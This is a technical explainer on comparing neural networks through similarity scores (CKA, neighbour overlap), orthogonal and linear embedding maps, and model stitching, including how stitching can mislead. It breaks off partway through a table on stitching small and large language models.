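# Stitching and linear translation between specialised-model and language-model embeddings

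## Embeddings, similarity scores and maps between models

Model stitching and embedding translation are methods for comparing separately trained neural networks. A researcher takes one network's internal vectors, converts them with a small fitted function, and checks whether a second network can use the result. The usual alternative is to run matching inputs through both networks and compute a similarity score, a single number that measures how alike their internal vectors are. Both approaches rely on the observation that networks with different designs and training data often arrange their inputs in similar ways, even though the numbers in their vectors differ.

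A neural network works in layers. In the simplest case, each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix of weights learned in training, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and passes on the resulting vector. An *embedding* is a vector that a model uses to represent an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a stretch of DNA. An *encoder* is a model, or part of one, that turns an input into an embedding. A language model, which predicts text, splits its input into word pieces and computes a vector, called a *hidden state*, for each piece at every layer. A sentence's embedding is often the average of its hidden states at one layer.

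Embeddings are useful because the distance between them reflects how similar their inputs are. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) gives the standard example, in which the embeddings of two cat images are close together and those of a cat and a car are far apart.

When researchers connect two models, they take vectors from the *source*, convert them and insert them into the *receiver*. Both models are normally *frozen*, meaning that their weights do not change while the researchers fit the map between them. If the receiver kept learning, its success might come from the new training rather than from the source. The source is often a *specialised model*, trained on and used for one kind of data, such as images, proteins or molecules.

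### Why raw coordinates do not match

Suppose one model represents three inputs as points in a plane, and a second model represents them as the same points rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise about the origin.

| Input | First model | Second model | Cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| B | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 0 |
| C | (0, 3) | (−3, 0) | 0 |

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each of A, B and C, the cosine between its vectors in the two models is 0, which indicates no similarity. But the distances between the points are the same in both models: √2 between A and B, √10 between A and C, and √8 between B and C. Rotating the second set back by 90 degrees restores the first set exactly.

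Real training produces the same mismatch. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Embedding Models Meet* that the loss functions used to train embedding models usually depend only on distances or dot products between embeddings (a dot product multiplies matching entries and adds them up). Rotating or reflecting the whole space changes none of these, so the loss is the same for every orientation.

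*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) notes that representations inside a network can vary even more freely, because multiplying a layer's output by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by the inverse leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The paper adds that such changes do affect training, and that networks trained from different random starts develop similar dominant directions. Two models' vectors may also differ in their number of dimensions. In Maiorca's example, one model represents "fluffy Persian cat" with 512 numbers and the other with 2,048, so the cosine between the two vectors can't be computed.

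Face recognition provides a real example similar to the toy one. ArcFace and AdaFace are face-recognition models with 512 numbers per embedding. In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) took the ArcFace embedding of a photograph and looked for its nearest neighbour among AdaFace embeddings. They used a dataset of 500 people, 150 of whom were reserved for testing. The nearest neighbour showed the right person 0.57% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing among the 150 test identities. After they fitted one rotation, with reflection allowed, on photographs of the other 350 people, the rate rose to 98.53%.

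### Two scores that do not depend on the axes

A similarity score avoids the problem by comparing relations among inputs, which a rotation leaves alone. The best-known example is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. Run n inputs through both models, stack the embeddings as the rows of two matrices X and Y, and subtract from each column its mean. Kornblith and colleagues define the linear version as

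CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is an easier way to read it. XXᵀ is a table of dot products between every pair of inputs in the first model, and YYᵀ is the same table for the second. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, with each treated as one long vector. It runs from 0 to 1, and for the three points above it is exactly 1.

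Shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale do not change CKA, but uneven stretching does. This matters when comparing CKA scores with maps between models. For example, one model's embeddings might have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, while a second model has the same embeddings with the first coordinate divided by ten and the second multiplied by ten. The linear CKA between the two models is about 0.02, even though rescaling the coordinates recovers the original embeddings exactly.

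Kornblith and colleagues regard this sensitivity as a merit, because the directions of large variance are consistent across networks and useful across tasks. They also prove that a score unaffected by any invertible linear change gives all full-rank sets of embeddings the same value once the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. The drawback of this sensitivity is that directions of small variance barely affect the score, even if some task depends on them.

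*Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap* uses less of the geometry. For each input i, find its k nearest neighbours in the first model, Nˣ(i), and in the second, Nʸ(i), and average the shared fraction:

m(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nˣ(i) ∩ Nʸ(i)| / k

With k = 10, an input with three neighbours in common contributes 0.3. The neighbours' order and distances don't affect the score, and neither does anything outside the nearest k. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) chose this score in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* after CKA showed only a very weak trend. They reasoned that the precise similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be critical.

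Neighbour overlap and CKA scores are hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated models would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the expected neighbour overlap for two unrelated models is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of inputs, while the chance level of CKA grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. For example, two unrelated models that each have 1,000 equally varying dimensions get a linear CKA of about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs. Real embeddings vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller. Picking the best-matching pair of layers, a widespread practice, raises either score further.

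Neighbour overlap also depends on the size of the collection. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared an image model with a language model at k = 10. The overlap was 0.135 when the neighbours came from 1,024 image–caption pairs and 0.008 when they came from 15 million.

### Maps, from rigid to flexible

A map provides more than a similarity score, because it converts every vector in the source model's space into a vector in the receiver's. But a function with enough freedom can send any set of distinct points to any other set, as a lookup table does, so a map's success is informative only to the extent that its form was restricted.

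The most rigid kind in common use is the *orthogonal map*, a rotation or reflection, which keeps all lengths and angles. Finding the best one is called the Procrustes problem: choose Q to minimise ‖XQ − Y‖ subject to QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. It has a closed-form solution. Compute XᵀY, which records how strongly each source coordinate goes together with each receiver coordinate. Its singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, writes it as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ only stretches. Discard Σ, and the answer is

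Q = UVᵀ

If Y is an exact rotation of X, as in the three-point example, the method returns that rotation. The method requires vectors with the same number of entries, so researchers usually pad the shorter ones with zeros.

Maystre and colleagues prove that if two models nearly agree on dot products, some orthogonal map aligns their embeddings closely. If the typical (root-mean-square) disagreement is δ and the embeddings have D dimensions, the average squared distance after the best orthogonal map is at most √(2D) · δ. For unit-length embeddings with 512 dimensions, √(2D) is 32. Cosines that agree to within 0.01 therefore guarantee an average squared distance of at most 0.32, which means an average cosine of at least 0.84 between a mapped vector and its true match. At a disagreement of about 0.06, the bound is uninformative, because unrelated unit vectors have a squared distance of about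 2. This is a worst-case bound, and real pairs of models can do much better.

A *linear map* may also stretch, shear or drop directions. Least squares finds the matrix W that makes XW closest to Y. When examples are scarce the fit becomes unstable, and the usual remedy is a *ridge map*, which adds a penalty α on large weights:

W = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Setting α to zero gives plain least squares. Centring X and Y beforehand and adding the receiver's mean back afterwards supplies an offset, which makes the map *affine*. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) call agreement up to an affine map "weak alignment" and a one-to-one match between individual units "strong alignment". They prove that if a task makes real use of every unit in a layer, exact weak alignment at that layer and the next implies strong alignment at the earlier layer. The proof does not establish how closely large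 trained networks meet that condition.

A small nonlinear network is more flexible still, because it can bend the space as well as stretch it. *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (2026) uses one as a baseline, with a single hidden layer of 512 units and a nonlinearity that replaces negative values with zero.

An orthogonal map between two 512-dimensional spaces has 130,816 degrees of freedom, a linear map has 262,144, and a network with one hidden layer of 512 units has about 525,000. With this much flexibility, a good fit on the training examples is weak evidence that the two models have anything in common. If there are 512 or fewer training examples and their source vectors are linearly independent, a linear map fitted by least squares can reproduce every target vector exactly, even when the models are unrelated. Evidence of shared structure therefore has to come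 from examples held out of the fitting.

A less constrained map does not always do better on held-out examples either. For ArcFace and AdaFace, Rubab and colleagues got 97.64% with an unconstrained linear map, slightly below the 98.53% they got with a rotation. From AdaFace to KPRPE, a face model with a different architecture, the linear map did better, with 83.72% against 77.99%. On a second dataset the gap between those two methods nearly disappeared, so which map does better can depend on the data as much as on the models.

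### Paired and unpaired data

All these formulas assume that row i of X and row i of Y describe the same item. Such *paired data* might be one text run through two encoders, an image and its caption, or a protein and a written description of its function. CKA and neighbour overlap need pairs, as the maps do, and shuffling the rows of Y reduces both scores to their chance level.

With *unpaired data*, a researcher has two collections of vectors and no list of which belongs with which, so finding a map also requires finding the matches. The distances within each collection can make this possible. In the three-point example, the distances √2, √8 and √10 are all different, so one could erase the labels A, B and C in the second model and recover them from the distances alone. If the points had formed an equilateral triangle, all six matchings would have fitted equally well. Finding a map without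 pairs therefore requires the two spaces to agree in shape, and that shape to be irregular enough to determine the matching.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known explanation for why models trained on different data should have similarly shaped embedding spaces is the Platonic representation hypothesis. Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks "trained with different objectives on different data and modalities" (kinds of data, such as images or text) are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough model of either should recover the structure of the world that produced both.

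"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" describes three pressures that push different models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger models are more likely to find the best available solution. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

They also work out an idealised case. Some encoders learn by telling apart observations that occur near each other from observations drawn at random. In the ideal case the dot product of two embeddings then comes to equal, up to a constant,

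log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than chance would predict. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same for images and for text. An image encoder and a text encoder would then end up with the same dot products apart from the constant, which centring removes, and a rotation would carry one onto the other. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so the argument holds only approximately outside the ideal case.

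Huh and colleagues write that if two representations are aligned, moving between them should be "a simple function that's easily obtained". They add that the convergence their hypothesis predicts might let researchers find mappings without paired data. But the highest neighbour overlap between vision and language models in their main comparison was 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether that is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot unexplained. Later work, including that of Gröger and colleagues and of Koepke and colleagues, disputes how much convergence such scores show.

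They limit their argument to systems optimised to do well on many tasks, which is the caveat most relevant to specialised models. A system that predicts protein structure and one that keeps a car in its lane may share very little, because a narrow task can reward shortcuts that have no use elsewhere.

### Latent generality and ease of mapping

*Latent generality* is knowledge or structure inside a specialised model that would support tasks outside its own domain. A protein model would have at least some if its internal organisation also helped with an unrelated problem, but none if it could help only with questions about proteins, however good its answers.

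*Ease of mapping* has three parts: how simple the map can be, how few pairs it needs, and how little performance is lost. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) report results on all three in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*. They took six frozen image encoders, trained a classifier on the embeddings of one, and fed it embeddings from another. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, average accuracy was 0.95 when the classifier used its own encoder's embeddings and 0.16 when it used another encoder's raw embeddings. Accuracy was 0.93 when a rigid (orthogonal) map translated the other encoder's embeddings first. Fitting the map took roughly as many pairs as the embeddings had dimensions, which is few by the standards of model training. The loss was larger for text encoders on DBpedia, a text-classification dataset, where accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.66.

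The three parts also trade off against each other. On CIFAR10, the unconstrained linear map reached only 0.88, less than the orthogonal map, even though it can represent any rotation. It probably had too few pairs to fit its extra parameters. A claim that a map was easy to build is hard to judge without all three figures.

Similarity scores can be low when mapping is easy and high when it is hard. The stretched model, for example, has a CKA of only 0.02 but a perfect linear map. Conversely, two models could sort images into the same ten well-separated groups but arrange the images inside each group in unrelated ways. Their CKA would be high because the distances between groups dominate it, but no simple map would find the right image within a group. Ease of mapping also depends on the direction of the map, while CKA and neighbour overlap are the same in both directions. Going from three dimensions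 to two may only require dropping one, but no map back can restore it.

The main argument for using a map is that a researcher can feed converted vectors to the receiver and observe what it does. A similarity score offers no such test, and Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that a high representational score does not generally mean that two networks behave alike. But the result of using a map depends on the source and also on how flexible the map is, how much information the pairs contain and how capable the receiver is. A capable language model might perform well even when a narrow encoder supplies little information. This leaves open whether an easily learned map is better evidence of latent generality than a high score, or only better evidence that two models describe the same items in compatible ways.

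## How model stitching works and when it misleads

In model stitching, a researcher cuts two trained networks at some layer and joins the first part of one (the source) to the second part of the other (the receiver) through a small fitted layer. If the combined network performs about as well as the receiver did on its own, the source's vectors contain information that the receiver can use. Identifying that information is harder, because the combined network can perform well even when the two networks agree much less than one might expect.

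### The procedure

Call the source A and the receiver B. Split each into the layers before the cut and the layers after it, so that A(x) = A₂(A₁(x)) and B(x) = B₂(B₁(x)). With S for the fitted layer, the stitched network is

h(x) = B₂(S(A₁(x)))

The experiment runs as follows.

1. Train A and B separately and freeze both.
2. Choose where to cut. Most studies use two networks of the same design and cut them at the same depth, so that the vectors on both sides have the same shape.
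3. Insert S, normally an affine map (a matrix plus an offset).
4. Fit S on training examples.
5. Run h and B on held-out test examples and compare their accuracy.

There are two main ways to do step 4. *Task-loss matching* trains S so that the whole stitched network gives the right answers. If y is the correct label for x, it minimises the average of

loss(B₂(S(A₁(x))), y)

Some researchers use B's own output as the target instead of y. *Direct matching* ignores the final answers and makes the converted vectors as close as possible to the ones B would have computed itself. It minimises the average of

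‖S(A₁(x)) − B₁(x)‖²

which is the least-squares problem from the previous section.

In an image network, a layer's output is usually a grid of positions with a vector at each one. S is then a *1×1 convolution*, which applies the same affine map at every position. This greatly restricts S. A 7 × 7 grid with 64 numbers per position holds 3,136 numbers, so an unrestricted linear map between two such grids would have about 9.8 million weights. The 1×1 convolution has 4,096, plus 64 offsets. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, are stitched the same way, with one affine map applied to every image patch or word piece.

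Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, summarise the outcome as a *stitching penalty*:

penalty = error of h − error of B

If B alone misclassifies 8% of the test images and the stitched network misclassifies 11%, the penalty is 3 percentage points. On their reading, a penalty of zero or less means that A's early layers are at least as good as the B layers they replaced.

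The definition uses the best S of the permitted kind, but training only approximates it. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) found that task-loss training from random starting weights sometimes got stuck at poor solutions, while training that started from the direct-matching solution did consistently well. A large penalty may therefore mean only that training failed to find a good S.

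### Why the layer must be simple

If S were a deep network, it could learn the task from almost any vectors that preserved the input, and we would learn little about A from the result. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by stitching an untrained network, with random weights, into a trained one. The penalty was high at later layers, so their 1×1 convolution couldn't make up for the random weights by itself. At the first few layers the penalty was low even with the untrained network, so a low penalty there is weak evidence that training gave two networks anything in common.

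The form of S also determines which differences between networks raise the penalty. If S can only reorder the entries of a vector, then reordering is the only difference that doesn't raise it. A 1×1 convolution can mix the numbers at one position but can't move them between positions, so scrambling the positions raises the penalty. Scrambling doesn't change CKA, because it is a rotation or reflection of the whole space, and CKA is unaffected by those.

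Stitching resembles an older method, the *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained directly on a layer's vectors. A probe measures whether the labels are linearly readable at that layer. Probes are poorly suited to comparing early layers, where the labels usually aren't linearly readable even if the layer is useful to the rest of the network. A stitched network passes the vectors through the remaining layers of a trained receiver, which supply the nonlinear processing that a probe lacks. When Bansal and colleagues retrained those layers as well, the result could fail to distinguish a trained source from a random one.

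### The early results

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching layers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They called the stitched networks "Franken-CNNs", after the convolutional neural networks (CNNs) that were then standard for images. Their receiver was AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers and which they had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced its first layers with those of three other networks: one trained on ImageNet, one on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, and one on a mixture of the two. They fitted the stitching layer by task loss on ImageNet images.

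AlexNet on its own had an error rate of 43%. Plugging in another network's layers with no conversion gave an error above 99%, which is close to guessing among 1,000 classes. The stitched networks did far better:

| Cut after layer | Source trained on ImageNet | Source trained on both | Source trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
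| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are generic image codes and that the fifth is more specific to its task. The penalty for the Places network grows from zero to 22 points, but even at the fifth layer the stitched network does far better than chance. The first-layer result now looks less impressive because an untrained source can also do well there.

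Bansal and colleagues asked more broadly whether networks that perform equally well have unrelated internals or roughly the same ones. Most of their evidence, from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (the small photographs in ten classes from the previous section), supports the second possibility. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights could be stitched at every layer with a penalty of at most about 3 points. On ImageNet, stitching networks trained without labels, by self-supervised methods, into a network trained with labels gave a penalty of at most about 5 points. A similar comparison on CIFAR-10 gave a maximum of 3 points, while the CKA between the same two networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.

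Other experiments varied the quality of the source. The early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000. Layers from a wider network improved a narrower one, but the reverse substitution did not help. A network trained only to separate animals from objects had layers about as good as those of a network trained on all ten classes, but only in the first half of its depth. Stitching can show that one representation is better than another, which Bansal and colleagues consider one of its main advantages over symmetric scores such as CKA.

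Working independently at about the same time, Csiszárik and colleagues compared task-loss matching with direct matching on networks that had the same design but different starting weights. With task-loss matching, the stitched networks came close to the receiver's own accuracy at most layers, and the worst case on ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, kept 80% of it. Direct matching did well at many layers but failed badly at several others.

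Csiszárik and colleagues also stitched an ImageNet source into a receiver trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes each. The stitched network kept 99.8% of the receiver's accuracy at the earliest cut and 97.0% at the latest. The 97.0% is less impressive than it seems, because always giving the more common answer for each attribute already yields 87.6% of the receiver's accuracy. Only the remaining 12.4 points are evidence that a network has learned anything from the picture, and the latest stitch preserved about three-quarters of that margin. They report this baseline and warn readers to keep it in mind.

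The same paper shows how far accuracy and CKA can diverge. The researchers stitched a network to itself with a layer that initially changed nothing, then trained that layer to reduce CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 for their ordinary stitches between networks of the same family, but accuracy hardly changed. The two measures are still related, since *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, can bound the error after stitching.

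### Stitching without a trained layer

It is also possible to connect two networks without fitting a conversion layer at all. Moschella and colleagues proposed a way in 2022, in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. Choose k items that both encoders can process, called *anchors*. Then replace each embedding e(x) with the list of its cosines to the anchors' embeddings:

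r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₖ)))

The previous section's three-point example, with A and C as the anchors, shows why this works. In the first model, B is at (2, 1) and its cosines to A and C are 0.89 and 0.45. In the second model, all three points are rotated by 90 degrees, so B is at (−1, 2), but the two cosines are the same. B therefore has the same list of cosines in both models, and any network that takes such lists as input can accept them from either model.

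Researchers first train the receiver on these lists, the relative vectors of one encoder, and can then swap in another encoder without further training. Moschella and colleagues used this to join halves of two autoencoders (networks that compress an image into a short vector and then reconstruct it) that had started from different random weights.

The method still needs paired data, because the anchors are a small set of pairs. It also corrects only for differences that preserve angles. In the stretched model from the previous section, the cosine between (1, 1) and (1, 0) falls from 0.71 to 0.01, although a linear map undoes the stretch exactly. However, swapping encoders involves no trained layer that fits the new encoder to the receiver, so if the swap works, the relevant angles must match in the two encoders.

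### Correct outputs from abnormal vectors

Training a stitching layer on the task does not reward it for reproducing the receiver's usual vectors. Suppose B₂ classifies a vector as a cat if its first number is positive and as a dog if it is negative, and B's own vectors lie near (1, 0) for cats and (−1, 0) for dogs. A stitching layer that outputs (50, 300) for cats and (−50, 300) for dogs would give perfect accuracy, even though B never computes vectors like these from a photograph. This can happen in many more ways in real receivers because their vectors have many more dimensions.

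In 2021, Csiszárik and colleagues started from the direct-matching solution and continued training on the task loss. As the stitched network improved, the CKA between the converted vectors and the receiver's own vectors fell.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, made the problem more visible by stitching layers at different depths. They trained 16 small image networks on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block to every block across all 256 ordered pairs of networks. A source layer fitted nearly every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, though they had expected it to fit only one or two at a similar depth. Accuracy stayed high even when vectors from near the end of one network were fed in near the beginning of another. Stitches from early source layers into late receiver layers did poorly, probably because one simple layer can't replace all the skipped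 blocks.

If stitching accuracy measures similarity, this pattern implies that a late layer is similar to almost everything before it. Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. Late layers may keep more detail about the image than people assume, or the stitching layer may construct unusual vectors that happen to produce the right class, which they called the "hacking" hypothesis. They tested the hacking hypothesis by comparing a stitching layer trained on the task loss with one trained to imitate the receiver's own vectors, measuring how far each layer's output was from those vectors. The output of the layer trained on the task loss was usually farther away, as the hypothesis predicts, but the difference was too small and inconsistent to settle the question.

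Balogh and Jelasity (2024) provide better evidence in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18 image networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. They then tested whether each method rated a layer as most similar to itself within one network, and to the layer at the same depth in another network of the same design. The table shows how often each method picked the right layer.

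| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Guessing would give 12.5% for the ResNets, which have eight blocks, and 8.3% for the transformers, which have twelve. So task-loss matching is barely better than guessing when it compares two transformers, though the other methods also do badly there. Its failure within a single network is more serious. Part of that failure is probably a ceiling effect, since many stitches reach nearly full accuracy and tiny differences then decide which one ranks first. Even so, a measure can't be used for ranking if it often scores a different layer as more similar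 to a given layer than that layer is to itself.

Balogh and Jelasity then tested the hacking hypothesis more directly. For each layer, they trained a detector to separate the receiver's normal vectors from abnormal ones, and ran it on the converted vectors. In most cases, the detector separated the output of task-loss matching from normal vectors almost perfectly. This happened even for some stitches between a layer and itself, where training had started from a perfect match. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts at the same depth. Direct matching produced abnormal-looking vectors only in stitches with low accuracy.

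They recommend direct matching for measuring similarity, and task-loss matching only for showing that two layers are incompatible. The second use makes sense because a method this permissive should succeed whenever success is possible. But the search can miss a match that exists, so a failure from one random starting point is weak evidence of incompatibility.

### Good stitches between networks that use different information

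A stitch that produces ordinary vectors may still connect networks that have learned different things. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this by controlling what each network learned. They gave each digit from 0 to 9 its own background colour in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so that a network could classify the images by shape or by colour. The receiver had learned from digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, which forced it to use shape. The source had learned from plain coloured squares without digits.

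On the images where colour and digit went together, the receiver alone was 97.8% accurate, and stitching in the colour network's first layers raised this to 99.9%. The usual reading of the penalty would imply that a network that distinguishes only colours represents digits better than one trained on digits.

These test images contained digits, so some shape information could have passed through the colour network. Smith and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a receiver trained on black-and-white digits, and fitted and tested the stitch on plain coloured squares. The stitched network was now counted as correct if it classified squares of one colour as "0", squares of another colour as "1", and so on. It scored 100% at every cut, while the receiver alone scored 99.0% on black-and-white digits.

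They then replaced the source network with random vectors. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they generated a cloud of vectors around a random centre, and they stitched these clouds into ResNet-50, an ImageNet-trained network that is 76.1% accurate on real photographs. Accuracy on the random vectors was only 4.8% and 4.1% at the first two cuts, but it was 96.6% at the third and 100% at the three later cuts.

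The previous section's counting argument explains the result at the last cut. ResNet-50 represents each image with 2,048 numbers just before its final classifier, more than the 1,000 random centres, so some linear map sends every centre to a vector that the receiver assigns to the matching class. Beyond that, the clouds only need to be tight enough to stay apart. Smith and colleagues also attribute their results to clustering, and found in a smaller experiment that accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0% as they doubled the width of the clouds.

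On this explanation, a good stitch late in a network shows that the source groups its inputs by class. It doesn't show what the source used to form the groups. Several of their other results fit this well:

- They stitched a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked at later layers, even though the network has to represent a 7 and an 8 differently in order to tell them apart.
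- A receiver that had learned ten bird species from images of their songs accepted vectors from an ImageNet network. The fitted layer assigned each of ten classes of photograph to one of the ten bird outputs. Accuracy was 15.4% at the first cut and 88.4% at the last, against the receiver's 78.0% on birdsong.
- An encoder trained on pictures of clothes, stitched to a decoder trained on digits, produced recognisable digits.

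Smith and colleagues also dispute the claim that a negative penalty identifies the better representation. The colour-only source had improved the digit network, but when they swapped the roles, the digit network also raised the colour-only network's accuracy, from 68.6% to 98.5%. By that claim, each network would be better than the other. Stitching the digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, from 97.8% to 99.5%, so the fitted layer must itself have contributed to the improvement. This is likely because the layer was trained on images in which colour indicated the answer, while the receiver was not.

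Some of this evidence is less damaging to stitching than it first appears. In the experiments with random clouds, birdsong and shifted labels, the layer was fitted on a different task from the receiver's own. Bansal and colleagues never proposed doing this, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. Colour is also an exceptionally easy cue. When Smith and colleagues ran the coloured squares through untrained ResNet-18 networks, a linear probe could still identify every colour, so nearly any source would have passed the colour test. Stitching did fail in harder cases. A source trained on a version of ImageNet in which object texture is no longer informative reached at most 49.2% when stitched into the standard ImageNet network, well short of the receiver's 76.1%.

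But the first colour experiment follows the usual procedure closely, and it shows that networks can stitch well without using the same information. This also matters outside toy data, because networks often learn *shortcuts*, cues that happen to predict the label in the training data but fail elsewhere. A network that relies on a shortcut could stitch perfectly into one that doesn't, if the examples used for stitching also contain the shortcut.

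### Invariance-aware stitching

Direct matching doesn't solve this problem. If the source's vectors fall into tight clusters by class, a linear map can send each cluster to the receiver's typical vector for that class, which is a normal vector for the receiver. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) confirmed this by experiment in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They trained a source on CIFAR-10 photographs with an added coloured pixel pattern that revealed the class. The source learned to depend on the pattern and did little better than chance on ordinary photographs. When they stitched it into a network trained on the ordinary photographs, agreement with the receiver was high in the deep layers, whether they used direct matching or imitated the receiver's final outputs.

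Their remedy uses the source's *invariances*, the changes to an input that leave its vector the same. A network that looks only at a coloured pixel gives the same vector to a photograph of a cat and to random noise with the right pixel in it. A network that recognises cats does not. The method looks for such differences in four steps:

1. For each training image x, start from random noise and adjust it until the source gives it nearly the same vector as x. Call the new image x′.
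2. Run the receiver on x′ and record the result.
3. Fit the stitching layer so that the stitched network gives the same result on x′.
4. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

If both networks use the same features, the receiver also represents x′ and x similarly, and the layer learns a conversion that works on real photographs too. If the source used only the pixel, the receiver's response to x′ is unrelated to cats. The layer then learns to reproduce that response, and the stitched network fails on real photographs.

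Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four sources to the same receiver: the receiver itself, a network of the same design with different starting weights, a network with self-supervised training, and the network that relied on coloured pixels. They compared each stitched network's class probabilities with the receiver's, image by image, because two networks can have equal accuracy and still disagree about some images. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement for all four sources in the deep layers. With the new method, agreement fell more steeply the more the source differed from the receiver, and it dropped to chance for the pixel network.

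When the researchers fitted the layer to the correct labels instead of the receiver's responses to x′, the pixel network stitched well again, which supports this interpretation. The artificial images must therefore have preserved the information that the source uses. The pixel network had stitched poorly because the receiver responded to those images differently.

The method also reduced a second kind of error, in which the stitching layer learns to use a cue that neither network had learned. The source network had been trained on ten ImageNet classes and the receiver on CIFAR-10, and the coloured pixels appeared only in the images for fitting and testing the stitch. To see how much the stitched network depended on the pixels, the researchers gave each class another class's pixels and measured how far agreement fell. Ordinary stitching relied on the pixels under every fitting objective. The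 new method made the effect much smaller, and often close to zero.

These results address the failures that Smith and colleagues described, at least for image classifiers. They don't establish that the new score is correct in general, because there is no independent measure of how similarly two networks work to check it against. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on cases where the answer seems obvious. They also found no best way to fit the layer. In transformers, fitting the layer to imitate the receiver's final outputs gave the highest agreement but also let the layer use more of the cues that neither network had learned.

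A low score may also exaggerate the difference between two networks. The artificial images start as noise and can look unlike anything in the training data, and two networks may respond differently to them while treating real photographs much the same way. This problem may affect the comparison between ordinary networks and *robust* ones, which have had extra training to resist small malicious changes to an image. The two kinds had looked functionally similar in earlier stitching work, but they looked less alike with invariance-aware stitching, and pairs of robust networks agreed most.

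The method also needs inputs that both networks can process, since the receiver has to respond to the same x′ as the source. Two image classifiers meet that condition, but a protein encoder and a language model generally don't, so the method in its present form can't check a stitch between them.

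## Linear maps between two language models

Two language models are an easy case for a linear map. Both take text as input, so a researcher can run the same sentences through each and collect as many pairs of hidden states as needed. If the map fails, a difference in subject matter can't be the reason, though it could be if one of the models were a protein encoder.

### Affine maps between small and large models

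Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched pairs of language models from the same family. Each pair had a smaller and a larger model that split text into the same word pieces. The researchers fitted two affine maps together, U from the small model to the large one and D in the other direction. If a and b are the two models' hidden states for the same word piece, the maps minimise the average of

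‖U(a) − b‖² + ‖D(b) − a‖² + ‖D(U(a)) − a‖² + ‖U(D(b)) − b‖²

with each term divided by the number of entries in the vector. The first two terms are direct matching. The last two penalise a round trip that doesn't return to its starting point.

They fixed a layer in the small model and picked the layer of the large model most similar to it by SVCCA. This score reduces both layers' vectors to their main directions and measures how strongly linear combinations of one set correlate with those of the other. They then fitted the maps on 180,000 samples of web text.

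The table shows the resulting loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct next word piece. A lower loss is better. "Small into large" means the early layers of the small model followed by the later layers of the large one.

| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Small to large and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
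| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 |
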